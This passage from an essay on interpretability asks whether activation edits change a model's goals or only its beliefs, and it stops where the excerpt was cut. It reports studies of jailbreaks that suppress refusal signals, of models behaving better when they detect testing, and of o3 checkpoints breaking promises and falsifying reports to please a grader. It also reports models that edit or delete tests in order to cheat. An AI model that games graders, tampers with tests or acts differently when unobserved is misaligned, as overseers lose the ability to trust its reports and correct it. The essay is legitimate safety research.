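Some models explicitly correct themselves while being steered off topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain various things while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions. It began to write about standing and sitting, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, though with a stray reference to optics. Llama-3.3-70B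 restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in under 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers.

If the target is the steered layer's activations, such a reaction doesn't break the condition that an intervention affect the outcome only through its target. The steering code changes only those activations, so any reaction must result from that change.

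If the target is the concept of body positions, whether the edit is fat-handed depends on what the model reacts to. Steering might strengthen the concept and push the model off topic, and the off-topic text might then prompt a correction, in which case the effect runs through the concept. But the later layers might instead detect that the activations are abnormal, regardless of which concept the vector represents. The edit would then be fat-handed, like a drug trial in which patients can tell that they have had the real pill. McKenzie and colleagues cite work by Lindsey (2025) suggesting that models can sometimes detect artificial changes to their activations.

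Without steering, the same model restarted in 7–13.5% of cases when given the off-topic openings, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. So the off-topic text alone can trigger restarts, without the model detecting the steering, and steering seems to make restarts less likely and less successful.

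The model's behavior after a restart is harder to explain. While the steering continued, its answers scored 8.7 for relevance with no prior text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written by the unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own corrections. The corrections may provide better context than an ordinary passage of the same length. McKenzie and colleagues also consider the possibility that the model uses the steering itself as a clue to what it should suppress, and their experiment can't rule this out.

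Researchers could test whether a model is responding to the concept a vector represents by adding random vectors of the same length, which disturb the activations without favouring any topic. If the random vectors had the same effect, the original vector's effect would be poor evidence about the concept. An edit to a model's goal needs a similar check, because a model that became more cautious after any large disturbance could appear to have acquired a safer goal.

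## Telling a goal from a belief or an input

Suppose an agent in a grid has always gone east and fetched a key. A researcher edits its activations, and it now goes west and fetches a coin. The edit may have made the agent value coins, but there are other explanations. The agent may mistake the coin for the key. It may believe the key is in the west, and pick up the coin only because it picks up whatever it lands on. Or the edit may have redirected its movements, so that it would go west whatever was there.

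Only the first of these is a change of goal. Mixing up the objects is a mistake about the input, and thinking the key is in the west is a false belief. Redirecting the agent's movements bypasses its goals and beliefs.

### What a goal does

Eronen's *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* uses the example of Jim, who says he is going to get a cup of coffee. Jane predicts that he will go to the kitchen because she thinks that he wants coffee and that he believes there is some in the kitchen. If he believed the coffee was finished, he would probably go to the cafeteria instead, but he would still want coffee.

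A goal is a variable that combines with beliefs about the situation to select actions, and that keeps its value when the situation or the available means change. If Jim wants coffee, where he goes depends on where he believes he can find it. The same action can come from different combinations of goals and beliefs. Jim might go to the cafeteria because he wants coffee and thinks the kitchen has none, or because he wants a sandwich.

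We can write the grid agent as a small causal model:

- Labels = which object it takes for the key and which for the coin
- Map = where it thinks each object is
- Wanted = key
- Move = a step towards the place where Map puts the Wanted object

Each explanation of the edit replaces a different equation. An agent that values coins has Wanted = coin, and one that has mixed up the objects has its Labels swapped. An agent with the false belief has a Map that always puts the key in the west and the coin in the east. An agent with redirected movements has Move always set to west. All four agents fetch the coin when the objects are in their original places.

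### Tests that separate the explanations

A researcher can start by swapping the two objects. An agent that values coins will follow the coin to the east, and so will one that mistakes the coin for the key. The other two agents will go west as before and come back with the key. Someone who looked only at what they brought back might conclude that their original goal had returned.

Another test is to change the means by which the agent can reach its goal. If a wall blocks the direct route west, an agent with redirected movements will walk into the wall, while the others will look for a way round. The researcher could also provide a helper that fetches whatever object the agent names. An agent that values coins will ask for a coin, but one that has mixed up the objects by sight will ask for a key. If it has mixed up the words as well, it will ask for a coin, though it might still try to open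 a lock with the coin.

The researcher can also tell the agent that one kind of object now carries a heavy penalty, or tell it truthfully where each object is. The researcher can test whether the agent looks for information by hiding both objects in new places, telling the agent so, and offering it either a map of the keys or a map of the coins. The table is based on the assumption that the agent believes what the researcher tells it and cares enough about the penalty to avoid it.

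| Test | Values coins | Mixes up the objects | Thinks the key is in the west | Movements redirected west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the objects | Goes east, gets the coin | Goes east, gets the coin | Goes west, gets the key | Goes west, gets the key |
| Wall off the direct route | Finds a way round | Finds a way round | Finds a way round | Walks into the wall |
| Offer a helper | Asks for a coin | Asks for a key | Asks for a key | Still goes west |
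| Penalty for keys | Still fetches the coin | Avoids the coin | Avoids the west | Still goes west |
| Penalty for coins | Avoids the coin | Still fetches the coin | Still goes west | Still goes west |
| Say which object is where | Fetches the coin | Fetches the key | Fetches the key | Still goes west |
| Offer a map | Chooses the coin map | Chooses the key map | Chooses the key map | Has no preference |

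Swapping the objects and penalizing keys are enough to tell all four agents apart, because each agent gives a different pair of results. Penalizing coins is enough by itself to identify the agent that values coins, since only that agent changes its behaviour.

But the list of explanations may be incomplete. In most of these tests, an agent that had come to like anything yellow would look the same as one that values coins. The researcher would have to offer it a silver coin and a yellow button to tell the difference.

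### Outcome devaluation in animals

The penalty tests come from research on animal learning, where psychologists call the method outcome devaluation. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams, who trained animals to perform a simple task, such as pressing a lever, for a reward. He then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea. When the animals returned to the task, those with only moderate training performed it less.

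The final test gave no rewards. An animal that got the unpleasant food again could learn from the experience to stop pressing, but without rewards it has to combine what it knows about the lever with what it has since learned about the food. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, note that heavily trained animals often keep pressing in such a test, but soon stop if pressing delivers the devalued food. When they keep pressing without rewards, they behave like the agent that always moves west. Psychologists usually call this a habit, meaning that the situation triggers the action whatever the animal now thinks of the outcome.

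Another test changes whether the action is needed to get the reward. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes experiments in which animals learn to press a lever for food and then get the food whether they press or not. They press less as a result. This test changes the animal's belief about how to get the food while leaving its desire for the food unchanged. Balleine and Dezfouli define an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive both to this kind of change and to changes in how much the animal wants the outcome.

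Some experiments use two actions and two rewards, such as a lever for food pellets and a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter lets the animal eat its fill of one reward, say the pellets. If the animal then presses the lever less but pulls the chain as much as before, general tiredness or sickness is an unlikely explanation. Penalizing keys and coins separately provides the same control for the grid agent.

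When behaviour doesn't change, it is much harder to say why. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that an animal may have a goal and still fail a devaluation test because it is confused, has forgotten something, or has trouble combining its beliefs with its desires.

The devaluation itself can also fail. In several studies, people learned to press keys for snacks, ate one of the snacks until they were full, and then went on pressing for it. Some researchers concluded that these people had formed habits after a single day of training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of them still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They ran a similar experiment with 107 students, but used money instead of snacks and changed one of the outcomes from a gain to a loss. Most participants adjusted their behaviour, whether they had trained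 for one day or three. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the change.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues conclude that experimenters should check whether the devaluation worked for each person, because a few people can account for a fall in the group's average rating of a snack. Likewise, if an edited agent keeps fetching coins after being told about the penalty, the researcher should check that it has absorbed the information. One way would be to offer it a coin in an unrelated task and see whether it refuses.

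### Defining agents by how they adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of test into a formal definition. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to block a pipe, but it won't adapt if someone widens the pipe, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It decides to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

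Choose right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7
Choose left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

If someone changes q to 0.1, these two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will choose left. The same happens if q stays at 0.9 and p falls to 0.25, because the mouse will then usually slip to the side it didn't choose.

The causal model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's decision D, its position X, and its utility U, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Kenton and colleagues give each of them a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism is p for X, q for U, and the mouse's decision rule for D.

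Picking the mouse up once and putting it on the left intervenes on X, but too late for the mouse to change its decision. Changing the ice for all future trials intervenes on the mechanism for X, and a mouse that learns about the change can adapt. If changing one mechanism changes the mouse's decision rule, the model has an arrow from that mechanism to the rule.

The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese, but the mouse cares about the ice only because it wants the cheese. To show this, an experimenter can make the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same wherever it goes. A mouse that knows this will no longer adapt to changes in the ice. In general, Kenton and colleagues treat a variable as valuable to an agent for its own sake if two things are true:

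1. The agent's decision rule still responds to the variable's mechanism when nothing further depends on the variable.
2. That response disappears when the agent's decision no longer affects anything.

This distinction adds another possible explanation for the grid agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent has always wanted treasure. It used to fetch the key because the key opens a treasure chest, but the edit has made it believe that a shop sells treasure for coins. The edit would then have changed the agent's belief about how to get treasure but not its final goal. To test this, the researcher can close the shop, make sure the agent knows, and then move the coins. If the agent still follows the coins, it values them for their own sake, or at least for some reason unrelated to the shop.

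Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system if five assumptions hold. One is that agents always respond to a change in a mechanism by choosing what is best for their goals. The agent that mixes up the objects breaks this assumption. Its goal is to get a key, but it follows the coin wherever the researcher puts it, so the procedure would identify the coin as the agent's goal. To infer goals from behaviour, the procedure relies on agents knowing how the world has changed.

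A trained network may not be an agent by this definition. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, someone alters a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat won't adapt, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known. They think the same is generally true of a policy that has finished training, because its weights no longer change, so they count the training process as the agent. A language model is a less clear case. It can adapt to a change that its prompt describes, so it might count as an agent for changes of that kind.

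### Why behaviour may not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour depends heavily on assuming that the agent is rational. They model an agent as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

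The proof is very short, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Another way to get the same behaviour from different rewards is to reverse both the rewards and the planner:

- Coin = 1, key = 0, and the planner picks the highest value: the agent fetches the coin.
- Coin = −1, key = 0, and the planner picks the lowest value: the agent fetches the coin.

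The first agent likes coins, while the second dislikes them and reliably does what it likes least. If we also reverse the signs of all the second agent's other rewards, it will behave exactly like the first in any possible test, including those in the table.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the second agent for being a more complicated explanation, because reversing every sign adds very little complexity. They also argue that the simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as the planner that ignores rewards. Observers therefore need assumptions about rewards or planners that they can't get from observation alone. People understand each other's preferences fairly well because they share many such assumptions, including ideas about which mistakes are common.

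Beliefs make the problem worse. Suppose one agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the coin is in the west, and values a coin at 1 and a key at 0. Another thinks there is a 90% chance that the key is in the west, and values a key at 1 and a coin at 0. Going west is worth 0.9 to both of them. Unlike the two agents with opposite signs, these two should behave differently once the researcher shows them where the objects are. But if the second agent ignores the evidence, we again need an assumption, this time about how its beliefs respond to evidence.

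Looking inside the network only partly solves this problem. A researcher might find that the network computes one number for each object and that the agent goes to the object with the higher number. The numbers could measure how much the agent likes each object or how much it dislikes each one, and choosing between these readings requires assuming that agents go for what they like. Nobody is likely to object to that assumption. It is riskier to assume that an edited agent's beliefs still follow the evidence, because the edit may be what stops them from doing so.

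### Intervening on minds

Philosophers of psychology have a similar worry about interventions on people. In *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, Campbell thinks that much of the research on psychological causes fits interventionism well, but he sees a problem in explaining how reasons can be causes. Kaiserman (2018) reports in *Interventionism and mental surgery* that Campbell objects to cutting a psychological state off from its other causes, as Woodward's second condition requires, because this would suspend the person's own rational control. Campbell concludes that interventionists must amend their account before applying it to psychology.

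Jim believes there is coffee in the kitchen because he saw a full pot, and he would stop believing it if he found the pot empty. If a surgical intervention fixed the belief, he would go on believing it even while looking at the empty pot. We could find out what Jim does in that condition, but it isn't obvious that we would learn much about how he acts when he is thinking for himself.

The same thing can happen to the grid agent. If the researcher's code overwrites the agent's Map at every step, the agent can stand in the west with no key in sight and still "believe" that the key is there. No evidence will correct it. Its behaviour will then look much like that of an agent that wants to be in the west. An edit that holds a belief fixed can therefore make it look like a goal, because goals are supposed to stay the same when the evidence changes. (Goals can respond to reasons too, of course.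 An assistant should change what it is trying to do when a user gives it a new instruction.)

Soft interventions avoid the problem because they leave the target's other causes in place. Psychologists use them routinely. Eronen describes experiments in which people watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat and later hear that the hat was red. Many then report a red hat. The experimenter has changed what they believe by giving them information, but their memory and reasoning still contribute to the belief.

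Such experiments can still support causal claims, as in the earlier example of income and health. Woodward points out in *Reflections on Some Strategies for Causal Inference in Psychiatry* that they can do so even if an unknown factor affects both the cause and the effect. That seems a good answer to Campbell. A researcher who wants to change the grid agent's belief could likewise edit its Map once, at the start, and then let it update normally.

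A soft intervention must still affect the outcome only through the supposed cause, which is difficult to achieve. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both soft and fat-handed, and that nobody has the conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from them. For example, telling Jim that the coffee has run out changes his belief about the coffee, but it may also annoy him or remind him that he prefers tea.

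Random assignment doesn't solve this. It makes it likely that those who hear the news and those who don't are similar beforehand, but the news itself then causes the annoyance. Eronen also argues that researchers can realistically hold confounding factors fixed only for groups of people, and that they can't infer from a group's results what causes what in any one person.

Eronen was more optimistic about the pickpocket experiments. He thought that large groups, random assignment and the usual precautions made it likely that the misinformation caused the effect. He may well be right, but "the misinformation changed the reports" is a weaker claim than "the changed belief changed the reports". Some people might remember a black hat but say it was red because they want to agree with the experimenter. The misinformation would still have changed their reports, but not by changing their belief about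 the hat.

Many philosophers, including Woodward, nevertheless think interventionism allows psychological states to be causes. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, argues that psychologists explain behaviour by saying how it would have differed if an intervention had altered a person's psychological states. He draws his examples largely from theories that treat perception as a form of statistical inference. An explanation of this kind could be true even if no available experiment altered just one state. Eronen's argument therefore seems to me to raise a problem for finding psychological causes, but to give us little reason to doubt that they exist.

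Woodward's work on psychiatry suggests two ways to make progress with imperfect interventions. One is to look for the same result under conditions where the confounding factors probably differ. For the grid agent, the researcher might try to instil a preference for coins in three separate copies, using a steering vector in one, a patch in another and an instruction in the third. Each method may have side effects, but the three are unlikely to share the same ones. If all three agents follow the coin when the objects swap places, ask the helper for a coin and avoid coins that carry a penalty, a change of goal becomes a much better explanation than a side effect.

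The other is to separate an edit's direct effect from its effect through other variables. Woodward uses the equations

Z = aX + bY
Y = cX

Let X be the strength of an edit, Y the agent's belief about where the key is, and Z the agent's tendency to go west. If a = 0.1, b = 0.8 and c = 0.75, the total effect of X on Z is a + bc = 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. Holding the belief at its unedited value leaves only 0.1, so most of the effect came through the belief. A real agent's goals and beliefs probably won't combine by simple addition, but the researcher can still restore the belief and see how much of the new behaviour remains.

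A researcher can do this in a network by patching in the belief's encoding from an unedited run. They can also run the same agent from the same starting point with and without the edit, so Eronen's worry about groups and individuals mostly no longer applies. His worry about fat-handedness remains, because the patch may restore part of the old goal along with the old belief. If the agent then goes back to fetching the key, the researcher still won't know whether the original edit had changed the goal or the belief.

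## Experiments that edited goal-like states in networks

Researchers have edited real networks in much the same way as the imaginary grid agent with its keys and coins. The closest match is a small network that solves mazes.

### A network that looks for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training the cheese was always in the top-right corner region, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close. Straight-line distance seemed to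 matter as well as the number of steps, even though the network can't move through walls.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and picked out 11 that were active wherever the cheese was.

In their first edit, a patch, they replaced the activations of these 11 channels with those from another maze and checked whether the network's most likely move changed at the square where the two routes split. Over 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. The 11% figure should be close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's location, so the patch is slightly fat-handed.

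A stricter control gave a weaker result. Across every open square in 30 mazes, patching the channels changed the probabilities of the network's moves by an average of 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. Patching 11 other channels, picked at random, changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. The original channels respond to the cheese, but most of their average effect remained when the cheese hadn't moved. Mini and colleagues point out that many trivial changes or a few important ones could produce the same average.

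In the second, much simpler edit, they set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one channel, to +5.5. The network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead there. For example, three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of 0.71. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 with one edited activation and 0.695 with one in each of the 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

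#### Seeking something else, or seeing it somewhere else?

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as retargetable. In terms of the grid agent, though, the edit seems to have changed the agent's Map, not what it Wanted. The network treated the false location much as it treats real cheese, which it sometimes ignores. When the patched activations came from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the network ignored that cheese too. A new goal of reaching a particular square probably wouldn't fail in the same circumstances.

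Another experiment by Mini and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. In most of the examples they describe, the network behaved just as it did when they removed the cheese from the maze. The vector worked in a different maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas an agent that had stopped wanting cheese would ignore it anywhere. They conclude that the edit probably stops the network from detecting cheese at that location, though they found a few mazes where this description didn't fit.

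Showing a change of goal would require a maze with two kinds of object, and an edit that made the network follow the second kind wherever it was. This network was trained only with cheese, so it may have no variable for what it seeks. The edit also stayed in place at every step, so, as with Campbell's surgically fixed beliefs, the network couldn't detect on arrival that there was no cheese.

A "top-right vector" is a better candidate for a changed goal. Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that a path led to its extreme top-right square, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the result to the network's activations drew the network further into the corner. They suggest that the vector raises the priority of reaching the corner. But it may only represent an open path to the corner, which is a fact about the maze. Subtracting the vector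 didn't make the network avoid the corner, which is some evidence against the first reading. Adding the vector in mazes where the extreme corner is already open could help decide between the two. This should make little difference if the vector represents an open path, but should still draw the network to the corner if the vector raises the corner's priority.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

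Researchers have come closer to separating an input from a disposition to act in language models that refuse harmful requests. Earlier work had found that a single direction largely controls refusal, and people often assumed this direction represented harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal.

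Zhao and colleagues examined two token positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which follows some standard markers that close the user's turn. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the closing markers were missing. When a model mistakenly accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position, but those for other accepted requests at the second. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the first position. They reported that in Llama 2 it had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction, which makes the two nearly perpendicular.

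Steering along either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show what each edit had changed. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The slides for the paper illustrate the typical results with two requests:

| Request | No edit | Harmfulness edit | Refusal direction added |
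|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The evidence about harmfulness is strong because the same edit has opposite effects on the model's wording. Adding the harmfulness direction leads the model to say "Sorry" when it responds to a request and "Certainly" when it is asked whether the request is harmful. A change in how the model judges the request would explain both results, but an edit that merely made the model more negative would not.

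The refusal direction is harder to interpret. Adding it changed the answer for the bomb to "No", more likely because the edit made negative words more probable than because the model now represented bombs as harmless. The same bias would leave the answer for the cake unchanged, since "No" was already correct. A reader raised a similar point in an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The researchers replied that the direction may trigger refusal words directly, and suggested investigating whether models have any higher-level concept of declining to answer. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would remove the confusion.

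In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) avoided the problem by removing the refusal direction instead of adding it. In the open model OLMo-3, this reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero but hardly changed a score for the model's moral judgements (0.73 versus 0.75).

People who attack models seem to exploit the same separation. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its representation of harmfulness. However, *HARC* (2026) reports that some kinds of jailbreak suppress the harmfulness direction, while others suppress the refusal direction.

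The harmfulness edit most plausibly changed whether the model represented the request as harmful, and the refusal edit changed something close to its output. Neither result shows that the model refuses *in order to* prevent harm. To test that, a researcher could tell a model that refusing a particular request will hurt someone. A model with the goal of preventing harm should then be more likely to comply, while one that just refuses whatever looks harmful should refuse as before.

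### The belief that it is being tested

AI companies often test a new model in staged situations, such as one where it could blackmail somebody. A model that recognises the situation as a test may behave well for that reason alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers tried to remove this recognition.

According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that the model's features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training and were active while the model read the emails in a blackmail scenario. When the researchers used steering to suppress these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that some of the steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders and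 others from contrasting texts, such as one that introduced a scenario as fiction and another that introduced it as real.

Anthropic did the same with its 2026 models. For Claude Opus 4.7, it used the same three contrastive vectors as before, according to the model's system card (the document that describes a model's tests and risks). Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested had a modest effect on deception and important omissions, slightly larger than in earlier models.

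If the steering changed only the model's belief that someone was testing it, its goals stayed the same, and part of its good behaviour had depended on that belief. The edit would then show something important about the model's goals without changing them. But a vector built from a feature for AI safety might make a model less careful whatever it believed about its situation. The contrast between fiction and reality doesn't quite match the belief about being tested either, because a person can play along with a story that nobody is using as a test.

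Researchers also cannot check the belief just by counting how often the model mentions it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an episode in which the model deleted a file of tests it had been told not to modify. The model never mentioned grading, but when Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short descriptions, the descriptions referred to a grader for about 10% of the tokens. The sparse autoencoder had no feature specifically for awareness of grading, perhaps because it was too small. Steering with sparse autoencoder features could therefore stop a model from talking about tests without removing all of its awareness of them.

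A useful check would be to apply the same vectors when the model has no reason to suspect a test, such as during routine work for real users. Removing a belief the model doesn't have should make no difference, so if the model still became more deceptive, the vectors must have changed something else. The other approach is to make the tests more convincing. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes developing realistic tests for high-stakes misbehaviour as a central but solvable problem.

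### Pain, moods and characters

Some steering vectors shift a model's behaviour on many tasks at once, as a change in its character or values might. People call these vectors persona directions when they are meant to capture a trait such as malice. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a closely related "pain" direction. Steering along it made a model choose harmful options over harmless ones, whether the harm fell on the user, other models or itself.

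The edit didn't simply damage the model. A 32-billion-parameter version answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly with the pain vector, 137 without steering, and 138 with a random vector.

If the vector gave the model a goal of escaping pain, the model's behavior should depend on whether a button brings relief. When the researchers compared a real relief button with a sham one, the steered model pressed again more often after the sham, by 58 percentage points. With a random vector, the difference was 52 points. The repeated presses thus depended mainly on whether the steering was still on, and hardly at all on its direction. At the strength used in the main experiments, steering along the pain direction even made the model choose relief less often.

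The pain direction also becomes active without steering when users insult the model or dismiss what it writes. But in 140 such conversations, none of the unsteered model's 560 first choices was a button that did nothing but harm. This may be partly because the option was so extreme, and *The Pain Axis* notes that the model might have chosen something milder. Still, the result suggests that the vector, at the strength the researchers used, produced behaviour that the natural state doesn't.

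The edit probably made the model tend to choose whatever the prompt describes as harmful, but it is unclear whether the model was pursuing harm. It might have been acting out a character in distress. To test this, a researcher could tell the model at the start that the wires are crossed, so the button labelled harmful is safe and the other one hurts somebody. If the model were pursuing harm, it would switch buttons.

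Emotion vectors raise a similar problem. Anthropic makes them from activations on stories in which characters feel a particular emotion, and reports that steering with them changes Claude Mythos Preview's preferences and behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, says that positive-emotion vectors made destructive actions more common and negative-emotion vectors made them less common. If so, a positive-emotion vector might work by making the model less cautious, without changing its goals.

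Anthropic also cautions that these vectors represent the emotions of whichever character is relevant, including the user or somebody in a story, and not just the assistant. It adds that they reflect the immediate context more than any lasting state. Both cautions apply to any attempt to read the vectors as goals, because a model's goal would have to be its own and persist while the model pursued it.

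### Editing beliefs to reveal a goal

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs rather than its goals, and used the resulting change in its behaviour to infer what it was pursuing.

Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether reinforcement learning teaches models to do whatever the grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores their work during training. A model that does this behaves the same as one that does what developers want, as long as the grader rewards what developers want. To tell these motives apart, the researchers made models believe that the grader rewarded something different from what developers wanted.

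They did this by fine-tuning a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one version of the documents, the grader prefers Python code with list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list) and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the other version, the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how an AI model behaves, so the model can't just copy an example. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on each version and compared how often the two copies used comprehensions:

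gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers them) − logit(rate when the leadership prefers them)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If the rates are 80% and 20%, the gap is 1.39 − (−1.39), or about 2.8. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader.

The researchers needed two opposing preferences because changing one belief turned out to change others. Their early experiments described the wishes of only one authority at a time. When a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law and started using comprehensions. Someone who looked only at its code might have concluded that it was trying to please the EU. Specifying what both authorities want prevents the model from inferring one's wishes from the other's.

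#### Testing the method on planted goals

Højmark and colleagues could check their method because they had trained the goals into the model. They told the open model gpt-oss-120b to act on behalf of users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and kept the runs in which it did so. They then removed the instruction, rewrote the model's reasoning so that it presented pleasing that authority as the model's own aim, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each authority. Of the models in this section, these copies come closest to having an edited goal that the researchers know in advance.

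On short Python tasks, the method identified the planted goal in all three copies. For example, when the documents gave the grader and users opposite preferences, the copy trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them than when users did. Across four sets of tasks, almost all the gaps favoured the authority that the copy was trained to please. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets. Højmark and colleagues think this copy had learned its goal least well, and the original model already leaned towards the grader. The copy still favoured users more than the original did.

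Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. These results are useful because Højmark's team hadn't trained the models, and the team's documents never mentioned editing tests as a way to cheat.

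#### A real training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, leadership or EU law. When the documents described conflicts between two of the other authorities, the gaps between them changed little during training. This control makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to the documents.

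The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needs the tool to finish the job. These are the rates at which it broke its promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

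The late checkpoint broke its promise far more often when it believed the grader would reward doing so. In some runs, it described the conflict in its reasoning and then chose what the grader wanted. The pattern also appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

Here the researchers edit a belief and infer the goal, following the logic of outcome devaluation in animals. The inference assumes that fine-tuning changed nothing else that matters. Højmark and colleagues say they didn't compare the original and fine-tuned models on a broad range of unrelated prompts, which would be a sensible check. They also found that models sometimes failed to recall the documents during complicated tasks, so a small gap might reflect failed recall of the grader's preferences rather than indifference to them. Both problems are less serious for the comparison between checkpoints, because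 the researchers tested several such explanations for the rise and none accounted for it adequately.

The experiment can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. Kenton and colleagues' criterion suggests a way to tell them apart. Experimenters could add to the documents that nobody uses the grades any more to train models or choose between them. If a model still followed the grader's preferences, it would seem to value approval for its own sake.

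The planted goals would also allow a direct test of edits to activations. A researcher could take the copy that pleases the grader, find a direction that supposedly encodes this goal, and steer the model towards pleasing users. If the edit changed the goal, the gap between grader and users should reverse for all three coding styles that Højmark and colleagues used, and the model should still correctly recall what the grader and the users each prefer. If the edit only confused the model about who wanted what, its answers to questions about the documents should show that. Højmark and colleagues mention a related experiment by Anthropic, in which steering against Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But nobody had planted a goal in that model, so the result could not be checked against a known goal.

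### Where an edit works and where the information is

Before editing a goal, a researcher usually looks for the place where the network encodes it. Surprisingly, though, the place where a network encodes a fact turned out not to necessarily be the best place to edit that fact.

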